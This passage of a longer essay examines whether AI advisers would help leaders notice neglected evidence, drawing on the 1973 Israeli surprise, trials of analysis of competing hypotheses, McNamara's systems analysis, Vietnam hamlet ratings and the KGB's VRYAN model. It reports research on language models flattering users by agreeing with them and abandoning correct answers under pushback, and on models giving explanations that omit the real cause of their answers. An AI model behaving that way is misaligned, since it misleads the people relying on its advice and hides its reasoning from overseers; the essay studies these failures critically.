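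Some of the missing evidence was never collected. Israel had secret listening devices called the "special means of collection". Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that from June 1973 the military used them only intermittently, to avoid detection, and that only Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, could order them turned on. The scholar Uri Bar-Joseph considers them the key to the surprise, because Israel's leaders had such faith in them. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, asks whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors when he implied that the devices were working. If the devices were off, leaders could have been reassured by a silence that was not evidence of anything.

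Software could have shown leaders which devices were switched on, but only if Zeira had given it that information. The devices also complicate the usual explanation of the surprise, that a shared set of assumptions was to blame. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2023) questions that explanation.

### Trials of an earlier remedy

Intelligence agencies were trying to stop analysts from discounting evidence long before language models existed. After the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required analysts to use "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures for reaching a judgment. One of the best known is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence in a table, and rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with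 each explanation. They then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, without counting the evidence for it.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that this last rule can give odd results. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it. The method ranks a rival explanation higher even if only one of the five pieces weakly supports it, another weakly contradicts it, and the other three are irrelevant to it.

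Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half were trained in the method and used it, while the rest worked however they liked. All of them estimated the probability that a captive came from each of four fictional tribes. They knew how large each tribe was and how common each of 12 traits was among its members, so each probability had a correct value. Analysts who used the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others and 33 for random guesses. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

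The same researchers examined the analysts' written work in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019). The table shows some of their findings.

| | Used the method | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Took the size of each tribe into account | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

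The method made analysts more thorough, and they became much better at judging which traits were useful. But their conclusions were no more accurate, perhaps partly because the method includes no guidance on using background facts such as the size of each tribe. AI tools meant to find neglected evidence could have the same problem, since analysts can have all the evidence in front of them and still weigh it badly.

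The trial was an imperfect test because only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation. It therefore tested the method as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it. The task also named all four tribes, so analysts were unlikely to make the mistake that mattered in 1973, which was failing to consider the right explanation at all.

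Other trials have been similarly disappointing. One tested the version of the method taught to British analysts, using a scenario based on the pre-war intelligence about Iraq's weapons. It found no significant effect on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants' trust in a piece of information depended most on whether someone might be lying. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that laying out evidence in Heuer's table did not reduce the bias among 161 university students and staff, although swapping the rows and columns did. They also tested 62 Dutch military analysts, most of whom showed no confirmation bias in the first place.

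Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more than the method did. In the tribe experiment, analysts' probabilities for the four tribes typically added up to far more than 100%. Adjusting them to total 100% cut the average error by 35%, and then averaging all 50 analysts' answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from cancelling out extreme answers, which also reduces error when the answers are random. But averaging also ranked the tribes more accurately, which it did not do with random answers.

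### Software that comments on a draft

Structured techniques also take time that busy analysts don't have, according to Steven Rieber, a manager at IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research agency. He described an alternative in DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*. His REASON programme would develop software that comments on an analyst's draft at the push of a button. In his example, the software points out an overlooked report that contradicts the draft's main claim, and the analyst becomes less confident in the claim.

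IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to an automatic grammar checker, but for evidence and reasoning. The software would identify strengths and weaknesses in an argument and help analysts decide which explanation has the most support. It would not write the report, and analysts could reject its comments.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites "Curveball" as an example of what the programme is meant to prevent. Curveball was the source of virtually all the American intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities, and he had made it up. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and the signs that he was lying did not reach policymakers. Software like REASON might have shown the contrary evidence to the analyst writing the report. It would have done less about more senior people who knew of the doubts and did not pass them on.

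IARPA planned for an independent team to test whether the software helps analysts find valuable evidence, judge arguments and write better reports. IARPA does not appear to have published any results. Proposals were due in May 2023 and the two phases were to last 42 months in total, so even on schedule the work would not finish before November 2026. Rieber said before the programme began that no technology of this kind existed. Ordinary language models can now search documents and criticise a draft, so the main uncertainty is whether their comments make analysts' conclusions more accurate.

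Research on similar tools provides little evidence about whether AI advisers would point out what leaders have overlooked or tell them what they want to hear. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019) describes Cogent, an assistant for intelligence analysts that its developers say can detect when an analyst has looked only for supporting evidence. *SmartBook* (2023) had ten intelligence analysts and two Canadian decision-makers try software that drafts situation reports. Of these, 70% strongly agreed that most analysts would learn to use it very quickly, but this doesn't show that it improves their judgment.

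Some developers want to tailor reports to each reader. The Next Wave (2025), a US government journal, describes a workshop where more than 40 experts worked towards automating a daily report adapted to individual analysts. This could save time, but a report built around what an analyst already follows might leave out what the analyst has wrongly dismissed.

### Why models agree with their users

Sycophancy could make an AI adviser hide or play down contrary evidence. The usual explanation is that language models are trained on people's approval. Developers have people choose between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. People often choose a well-written answer that agrees with them, so agreement can raise an answer's score. An agency that adjusted its AI adviser according to officials' ratings would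 create the same incentive.

Preference training may explain less of models' sycophancy than researchers assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, models learn from large collections of example questions and answers. After that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

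The finished models were very sycophantic. When users described their beliefs before asking for an opinion, the models sided with them 92% to 94% of the time. When users disputed correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, the models switched to a wrong answer 43% to 68% of the time.

These models are far smaller than the ones a government would use, and larger ones may be less susceptible. But if the finding holds for larger models too, a government couldn't solve the problem just by refusing to train its AI adviser on officials' ratings. It would also have to examine the example answers, which the company that built the model may not disclose.

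*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they had shown they could answer. Stating a wrong opinion over several rounds changed more of their answers than stating it once. A minister who keeps arguing with an AI adviser might therefore get it to drop a correct assessment, then take its agreement as confirmation.

### Whether sycophancy changes decisions

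People don't necessarily follow a model that takes their side. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, including investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with a language model before deciding. The model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning.

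Yet talking to the model moved people away from their initial leaning on average. The gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, a modest effect. Decisions also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the model's information outweighed its bias, because even a one-sided conversation could bring up something the person had not considered.

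Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite, that the model would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. But instructing the model to be more sycophantic did increase the 29-point difference to 59 points, and the model then did less to moderate people's choices. Even this version did not make people significantly more extreme than those who had no AI.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early tests in which larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer, which suggested that sycophancy would grow. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy. The model they used in their experiment was about as sycophantic as the average one.

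This is good evidence against the fear that a sycophantic adviser must do more harm than no adviser. It is less reassuring about leaders who have already committed themselves, because the participants had only just formed their leanings and had little reason to defend them. Leaders who need to believe in a policy, as Japan's did in 1941, might use a model's supporting arguments and dismiss its objections. Their staff could also pass on only the parts of an AI's answer that the leaders would like.

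### Questions and summaries that decide the answer

An official can bias an AI's answer without meaning to. Someone who asks "Why is Egypt unlikely to attack this year?" is requesting a defence of the assumption that it won't. It would be better to ask what Egypt would be doing if it were preparing an attack, and which of those things analysts have seen.

Staff could check for this problem with a method from Conlon and Schwardmann, who sent each of the 54 models the same tasks with opposite leanings. Before a meeting about Cuba, for example, staff could ask a model about the options twice, once as if the president favoured a blockade and once as if he favoured air strikes. If the model's prediction of the Soviet response changed, the president's preference had influenced it.

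Even a neutral question won't help if the model is given only a summary that leaves out the evidence against the prevailing view. Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance of an attack. Five reports then arrive, each twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. One such report raises the chance only to about 10%, so staff might reasonably leave each one out of the summary as too weak to mention. Together, the five reports raise it to about 63%. A model given only the summary would have no basis for changing the 5% estimate, and leaders might take its answer as a second opinion on reports it never received.

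An AI adviser that read the original reports could avoid this, and could also check the ones that earlier readers had rejected. But it could make the opposite mistake if it treated the reports as independent, as the calculation does. If all five were about the same exercise, they might justify little more alarm than one. Brookings also warns that agencies tend to collect evidence on the explanation they already favour, so the original reports may be skewed towards it.

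### When several models agree

Leaders could try to guard against a bad answer by consulting several models. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Suppose five advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- exactly three are right 30.9% of the time
- exactly four are right 36.0% of the time
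- all five are right 16.8% of the time

If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single adviser.

Shared errors matter even more when the advisers are unanimous. Five advisers who all gave the same answer would be right about 99% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 70% of the time if they shared every error, in which case they would always agree. A leader couldn't tell from the matching answers alone which was the case.

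AI models appear to share many of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At that level, averaging three equally accurate models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, averaging three equally accurate people would reduce error about as much as averaging 2.1 independent forecasters.

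Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Surprises affect human forecasters in the same way, but the human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

The same problem appears on questions with fixed answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when they were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got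 wrong.

Models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes about an adversary, and giving them all the same staff summary would add another shared source of error. Consulting a specialist who has worked from different sources could therefore help more than consulting another model. Averaging the British analysts' answers reduced error, and most of the reduction came from combining only two or three people's answers.

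Disagreement among models may be more useful to a leader than agreement. On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, even though the majority was often wrong. If staff asked several models to explain an adversary's behaviour, they could investigate the explanations that only one model gave. They would still have to find evidence for or against each explanation, because the number of models that support it doesn't show whether it is right.

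## Whether computed advice makes weak judgments look certain

Experts often disagree about what the evidence means, even when staff have gathered all of it. An AI adviser can hide that disagreement by taking a contested judgment as an assumption and showing the leader only the conclusions that follow from it.

Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 20% before they learn that the adversary has moved its missile launchers. One analyst thinks such a move is four times as likely before an attack as at other times. Another thinks it is twice as likely, and a third thinks it is equally likely either way. Their views imply a 50%, 33% and 20% chance of attack, respectively. If whoever sets up the calculation agrees with the first analyst, the leader reads "50%" and may never learn that the analysts disagreed.

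Governments used computed advice about nuclear war long before language models existed. The two most useful precedents for checking whether such advice makes weak judgments look certain are the Pentagon under Robert McNamara and a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used in the early 1980s.

### Systems analysis in McNamara's Pentagon

McNamara became US defence secretary in 1961 and brought in economists from RAND to change how the Pentagon chose its forces. Their method, systems analysis, compared defence choices using explicit models of cost and effectiveness. *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (Hitch and McKean, 1960) had treated military planning as a problem of using limited resources efficiently. Charles Hitch became McNamara's comptroller, and his colleague Alain Enthoven later ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office.

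In *Oral History Transcript*, an interview for Lyndon Johnson's presidential library, Enthoven (1968) explains the steps analysts follow. They decide what a programme is for and how to measure its success. They then list the ways to achieve that purpose, estimate what each would cost, and look for the one that achieves the most for the money. When they don't know a number, they run the calculation with a low, a high and a most probable value. If the answer barely changes, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. If it changes a lot, the decision-maker has to judge which value to believe, and might pay for some insurance against being wrong.

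Enthoven wanted analysis to be "the servant of judgment" and never a replacement for it. His best example is a proposed system for shooting down Soviet missiles aimed at American cities. The Army calculated that it would work very well, using the official intelligence forecasts of Soviet forces. But the forecasters had assumed that the United States would not build such a system. The Army didn't mention this assumption, and its papers ignored the possibility that Moscow would respond with extra warheads and decoys. McNamara asked Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to go through the calculations together. They found that most of the disputed points made little difference, while the Soviet response, which had received very little attention, was decisive.

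The Army's papers are a clear example of a result that hid a judgment, but systems analysis also revealed that judgment. The method exposed other weak claims too. In 1961 the Navy presented a neat calculation of how many missile submarines the country needed, working back from a list of targets. The Navy never mentioned the Air Force, which had most of the strategic nuclear weapons at the time.

These corrections required a rival office with access to the same calculations and enough time to review them. They also required analysts to be modest about what they could calculate. Enthoven thought they could work out what would happen if the Soviets responded in a particular way, but not put a meaningful probability on that response. By that standard, an adviser shouldn't offer figures like the 68% and 10% in Peters's imagined forecast of China's response.

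Enthoven was defending his own record, and he could be overconfident. He had once told a Senate committee that big mistakes about the cost of new weapons had become much less likely. Within a year, many weapons were costing far more than projected, because his office's techniques had left out changes in technology and the economy.

### How much damage would deter Moscow?

A harder test is the standard that McNamara's Pentagon used to decide how many nuclear weapons were enough. It called for "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and Communist China as viable societies even after a well-executed surprise attack on the United States. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, summarising the 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* by Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith, says American forces had to be able to kill 20% to 25% of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet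 industry. Enthoven and Smith called this a judgment by the defence secretary that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

Their office calculated what different numbers of weapons would do:

| Explosive power delivered in retaliation | Share of Soviet population killed | Share of Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megatons | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
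| 200 megatons | 21% | 72% |

The second 100 megatons would add only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage, presumably because the first warheads would be aimed at the largest cities. Beyond 200 megatons the damage would keep rising, but the damage added per dollar would fall sharply.

The industrial part of the standard made little practical difference, since 100 megatons would already exceed it. The population part mattered more. Killing 20% to 25% of the population would take about 200 megatons or somewhat more, and at that point each extra warhead added much less than the first ones had. That is a sensible place to stop buying weapons, but it isn't evidence of what would deter Soviet leaders. The figures in the table would be the same if the loss of Moscow alone would have deterred them, or if they had been willing to lose 40% of their people to win a war.

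Other documents suggest that diminishing returns shaped the Pentagon's conclusions early on. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*, a staff paper from the early 1960s, Smith reports McNamara's conclusion that the armed services' larger proposals would destroy very few extra targets. In August 1963 a Pentagon paper used assured destruction to justify a force of 1,200 Minuteman missiles, which was a different argument from the one the Pentagon had made in the previous two years. A critic inside the government, in a comment published by the State Department, expected Enthoven to respond to objections by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures". That was one critic's suspicion, but it describes the danger well, because an argument that can change while its conclusion stays the same probably did not produce that conclusion.

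The standard also left little room for differences between adversaries. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, released a 1964 memorandum to President Johnson under the title *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation* (McNamara, 1964). In the released text, McNamara also assumes that the United States and the Soviet Union have the same general strategic objectives. This is mirror-imaging, although he at least stated it openly as an assumption.

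McNamara explained less in public. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he said that 400 American weapons could destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Enthoven's office had estimated that 200 megatons would destroy 72% of Soviet industry. McNamara may have meant "half" as a minimum, but listeners could not have worked out the assumptions behind his figures.

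Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* collects several official estimates from the period. Admiral Arleigh Burke thought 232 warheads would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union, and General Maxwell Taylor thought a few hundred missiles would deter it. McNamara's figure was equivalent to 400 megatons. Destruction and deterrence are different questions, but they are easy to confuse when the numbers are similar. According to a critique from Brookings (2012), this way of thinking gave officials an answer with "apparent mathematical precision", and a whole generation learned to rely on it.

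The Soviet Union never launched a nuclear attack, but that doesn't show the 20% to 25% figure was right. A much smaller threat might have deterred it, or its leaders might never have wanted to attack.

### Grading hamlets in Vietnam

In Vietnam, the Pentagon tried to measure conditions in hamlets, which were even harder to quantify than deterrence. From January 1967, American advisers graded every hamlet in their districts each month, using standard criteria for security, politics, and economic and social development. The military collected the grades in Saigon and entered them into a computer. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* describes the advisers in this Hamlet Evaluation System as "embodied sensors", whose observations became data that a machine could read.

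The grades ran from A for a fully pacified hamlet to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control. Researchers converted the letters to numbers, from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, which let them average the grades. A hamlet with excellent security but no working school or clinic might get the same score as one that was mediocre on every measure. The national total was a statistic built from officers' impressions of individual hamlets.

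*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) tested these ratings for the Army. Vietnamese interviewers questioned 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned the answers into grades and also used the interviews to make their own assessment of each hamlet. The table shows how closely the advisers' ratings matched the grades and the assessments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

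| Compared with the advisers' ratings | Overall | Security only | Development only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The researchers' own assessment | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | not measured | not measured |

The advisers' ratings were within one letter grade of the villagers' in 69% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67%. Even so, the study's summary calls the system "basically sound" for the whole country and for areas as small as a district. It does warn that the development ratings were less reliable and that some ratings of individual hamlets were questionable.

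The low figures partly reflect the sample. More than four fifths of the hamlets had a B or a C, and when grades vary so little, even good raters will seem to agree only weakly. Villagers may also have been wary of telling strangers what they knew. But other features of the study make the system look better than it was. Interviewing was too dangerous in the E and Viet Cong hamlets, where a mistaken rating might have mattered most. And 45% of the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs as a source, so the chiefs may have agreed with some ratings because they had supplied the information for them.

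Pool and colleagues reasonably argued that random errors in individual ratings tend to cancel out in a large total, but errors in the same direction don't. The advisers' ratings were at least a grade more optimistic than the researchers' in seven of 28 districts, and more pessimistic in only one. The researchers replied, correctly, that a steady bias would not distort the trend over time. But a leader who wanted to know how much of the country was secure would have received too optimistic a figure.

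Rough ratings like these can still be useful to someone who knows how rough they are. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used them decades later and found that violence against civilians varied with territorial control much as existing theories predicted. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, recommended a similar system for Afghanistan because commanders there were paying too much attention to enemy activity.

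### Did systems analysis mislead leaders about the war?

Critics often blame McNamara's faith in numbers for the failure in Vietnam. Enthoven and Smith replied that nobody had properly applied systems analysis to the war. *Too Little McNamara?*, Barrett's review of their book, reports their complaint that no one insisted on a systematic effort to understand the war. Their office had little part in the main decisions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the informal studies that Enthoven offered.

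Some of those studies contradicted official optimism. The American strategy of attrition aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong could replace them. Enthoven's office found that even if the military's inflated body counts were true, the enemy had enough men to fight on for years. Another study concluded that North Vietnam was replacing its losses from American bombing more easily than Washington had expected. Thomas Thayer directed much of the office's work on the war. He and his analysts also doubted attrition, partly because Communist forces could limit their losses by choosing when to fight.

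This is a good defence of Enthoven's office, but a weaker one of McNamara's Pentagon. McNamara requested the Hamlet Evaluation System, and body counts were also a quantitative measure, regardless of who collected them. Barrett also points out that the office's studies came after the government had committed itself to the policy.

Warnings that relied on people's judgment fared no better. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs ran war games called SIGMA, in which officials and officers played the governments involved. The games suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not make it give up and that the United States would be drawn into a larger war. The United States began sustained bombing in early 1965 and soon sent combat troops.

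Leaders seem to have given figures the most weight when the figures supported what they were already doing. Studies that cast doubt on attrition had less influence than they should have had if numbers alone made advice persuasive. An AI adviser's precise estimate might therefore do little to change a president's mind, but it could make the president much more confident in a decision it happened to support.

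### The KGB's computer model

Soviet leaders also had a computer model. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015, describes a program called VRYAN, from a Russian phrase for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The program is usually called RYaN, a name historians also use for the KGB's order to its officers abroad to watch for signs of such an attack. The KGB developed the program in the 1970s and began using it in 1979, after reportedly telling the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, that it could no longer assess the balance with the United States without a computer model.

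About 200 KGB employees supplied the model with data. It contained 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength, and reportedly relied on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The State Planning Committee contributed secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and would have preferred 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

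The model scored relative power, not the risk of an attack. The KGB's analysts linked the two through an earlier judgment that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. That judgment was doubtful, since the United States had a large nuclear advantage in the 1950s and did not attack the Soviet Union. But anyone who accepted it could read a falling score as growing danger, even if nothing had changed in Washington. In principle, a drop in Soviet currency reserves could have made an American attack look more likely.

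Using the Second World War as a guide was also questionable, because labour and natural resources matter much more in a war that lasts four years than in one that could end in an afternoon. A Politburo member could not have checked the weights, since reading all 40,000 at a minute each would take 83 eight-hour days.

The VRYAN model may still have been right that Soviet forces were vulnerable. American intelligence ran simulations to approximate the model, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that VRYAN would have shown that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the warheads they needed. A correct calculation of an enemy's capabilities can make a guess about its intentions seem more reliable than it is.

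The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The leaders reportedly received its results once a month, but the board could not tell how much the model influenced their thinking. The board found no evidence that the leaders had made contingency plans based on the scores, and the model apparently had no connection to military operations.

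### How much did the 1983 war scare matter?

The model's importance also depends on how frightened Soviet leaders were. The board believed some of them genuinely feared an American first strike in the early 1980s. During the Able Archer exercise in November 1983, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The board thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". It offered this as a plausible reading of incomplete evidence and hoped others would re-examine it.

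Others have disagreed, sometimes fiercely. The National Security Archive, which spent 12 years trying to get the review released, calls it the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real. But the Archive also quotes critics who describe research on the scare as "an echo chamber", and notes that the CIA played down the danger in 1984. According to another of the Archive's collections, historians have complained that many accounts rely on the same thin evidence. The collection's editors think the Soviets were both afraid and posturing. The Archive acknowledges that some documents suggest Soviet leaders exaggerated the threat to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Western Europe.

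The National Security Archive (2013) lists several features of Able Archer that were not routine, including an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers on 170 radio-silent flights, though sceptics have also described the exercise as too routine to alarm anyone. These features gave Soviet officers something unusual to notice, but they do not show how the Politburo interpreted it.

Even if the fear was real, it had many causes besides a computer. Relations had deteriorated since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Soviet leaders wrongly believed that the new American missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. So although RYaN is good evidence that a government can build a machine that turns a suspicion into a score, it does little to show that such a score has ever brought a country closer to war.

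By comparison, American analysts sounded certain without using a computer. In May and August 1984, the U.S. intelligence agencies wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the agencies had very little intelligence on what those leaders thought and had explained away facts that didn't fit.

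The board wanted analysts to give each major explanation two rough weights, one for how likely it was and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that Soviet alarm is propaganda and a 30% chance that it is real. Toning down an exercise unnecessarily would do 1 point of harm, while going ahead when the alarm was real would do 20. The expected harm is then 6 points for going ahead and 0.7 for toning it down. On these numbers, the United States should be cautious even though the alarm is probably propaganda, unless the chance that it is real falls below about 5%. A leader who read only the analysts' favourite explanation would miss this reason for caution.

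These weights are judgments too, and an official could give them false precision by stating them to two decimal places. But they let a leader see the disagreement. Someone who thinks the harm is 5 points, not 20, can change the number and check whether the result changes.

### Explanations that leave out the real reason

Language models make it harder to find the judgment behind a result. Enthoven could find the Army's hidden assumption by going through its calculations, and an engineer could at least have printed out the KGB's 40,000 weights. Nobody can read a language model's assumptions from its internal numbers in that way. Staff can ask the model to list its assumptions, and the list may be very helpful, but it may leave out the one that mattered.

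In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions to demonstrate the problem. They gave two early models worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell. The models' explanations gave plausible reasons for choosing A and did not mention the pattern.

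Models that reason at length before answering have a similar weakness. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints about the answer into their questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may mention such hints more often, but a president's staff would need to know whether the particular model they were using does.

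In a crisis, the hint might be one line in a briefing that calls the foreign leader reckless. The model could raise its estimate of the chance of an attack because of that line but cite troop movements as the reason. Staff who checked the reports of troop movements would find them accurate and might then trust the estimate more.

People also misjudge their own reasons, but an analyst's colleagues know from experience how analysts go wrong and can ask where a belief came from. A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any conclusion, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

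### Answers that change, and questions that help

Another difference is that a language model may give a different answer each time it runs on the same data, whereas the KGB's program would presumably have given the same score. The models in the nuclear benchmark gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. If staff run the model once, the leader won't see this variation. An official could also run it several times and pass on only the answer that supports their preferred policy. But if staff report all the runs, the leader can see from the variation that the answer is uncertain, which a Politburo member could not have seen from a single score of "45".

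The greatest advantage of a language model is that people can question it. An American official can ask which assumption matters most, or what would have to be true for the model's estimate to be wrong, and get an answer within a minute. By contrast, Enthoven's review of missile defence needed two offices and a defence secretary who insisted on it. A Politburo member couldn't ask the KGB's program how the score would change without the Second World War factors.

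Because the model's explanations may be unreliable, the best questions test its behaviour. Staff can change the contested judgment and run the model again. For the missile launchers, they could ask for an estimate based on each of the three analysts' views and show the president all three. They could also remove the line about a reckless leader and see whether the estimate fell. Enthoven used the same method when he calculated the effect of missile defence with and without a Soviet response. It works even if the model can't describe how it reached its answer.

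Staff can test a judgment by removing it from the briefing only if they suspect it, and they can't remove assumptions that the model absorbed in training. Starting a fresh conversation for each version of the briefing also helps, so that an official's earlier objections don't sway the answer.

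## Whose interests an AI adviser carries

Some of the judgments built into an AI adviser may favour the organisation that set it up, even if everyone involved is honest. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, described how this happens among human officials in *Essence of Decision*, his 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis. In one of his explanations, known as bureaucratic politics, a government's action results from bargaining among officials whose jobs give them different responsibilities, information and stakes. He popularised the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". For example, a general and a diplomat can sincerely see different dangers in the same crisis.

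The saying describes a tendency and has many exceptions. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted air strikes on Cuba, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who headed their department, was an early supporter of the blockade.

### How an agency's outlook gets into the tool

Suppose a defence ministry sets up an AI adviser. The ministry has more military reports than diplomatic cables, so it gives the model mostly military reports. Staff test the model on their existing war plans, so those plans become its default scenarios. They also tell it to include a military option in every answer, because providing such options is their job.

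Routine labels can have the same effect. In Allison's account, the Air Force told Kennedy it could not guarantee that a limited air strike would destroy all the missiles in Cuba, partly because it classed them as mobile. But moving them would have taken days. A model given the same manuals would probably have repeated the mistake.

An agency also has to tell the model what counts as success. Suppose the model estimates that an air strike has a 90% chance of removing an adversary's missiles and a 20% chance of starting a wider war. For a blockade, the figures are 60% and 5%. If the agency counts a war as being as bad as removing the missiles is good, the strike scores 70 and the blockade 55, so the model would recommend the strike. If it counts a war as three times as bad, the strike scores 30 and the blockade 45, so the model would recommend the blockade based on the same estimates.

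Success measures also affect which AI advisers keep their funding. The Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) bases future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. It also orders a review of funding for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Officials may use a system often because it is accurate or because it agrees with them.

A president who reads a one-page assessment sees none of these choices. Many of them are made in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any user's question. Anyone with permission to edit those instructions could change the advice every user gets.

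### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. Some of the agencies that estimated the size of the Soviet force also bought weapons. The Air Force could use a high estimate to justify more bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), written for a senior CIA official, lists the forecasts each had made the year before.

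| | Soviet missiles on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

Later in 1961, new information led the agencies to cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

The forecasts match what each service stood to gain, but self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Neither the CIA nor the State Department had missiles to buy, yet the CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was at least six times too high. In an earlier estimate, published as the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the State Department's intelligence chief also leaned towards the high end of a range from 140 to 200. The stated reason, that Soviet planners would think a larger force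 worth the extra effort, was a mistaken belief about an adversary's motives.

Thin evidence left room for both self-interest and honest error. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* contains a defence of the forecasts, which argues that the agencies' disagreement was unsurprising. Officials considered the threat too serious to wait for better evidence: "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers". A president who insisted on a percentage from an AI adviser would likewise force its operators to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions.

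### Would the richest agency have the strongest adviser?

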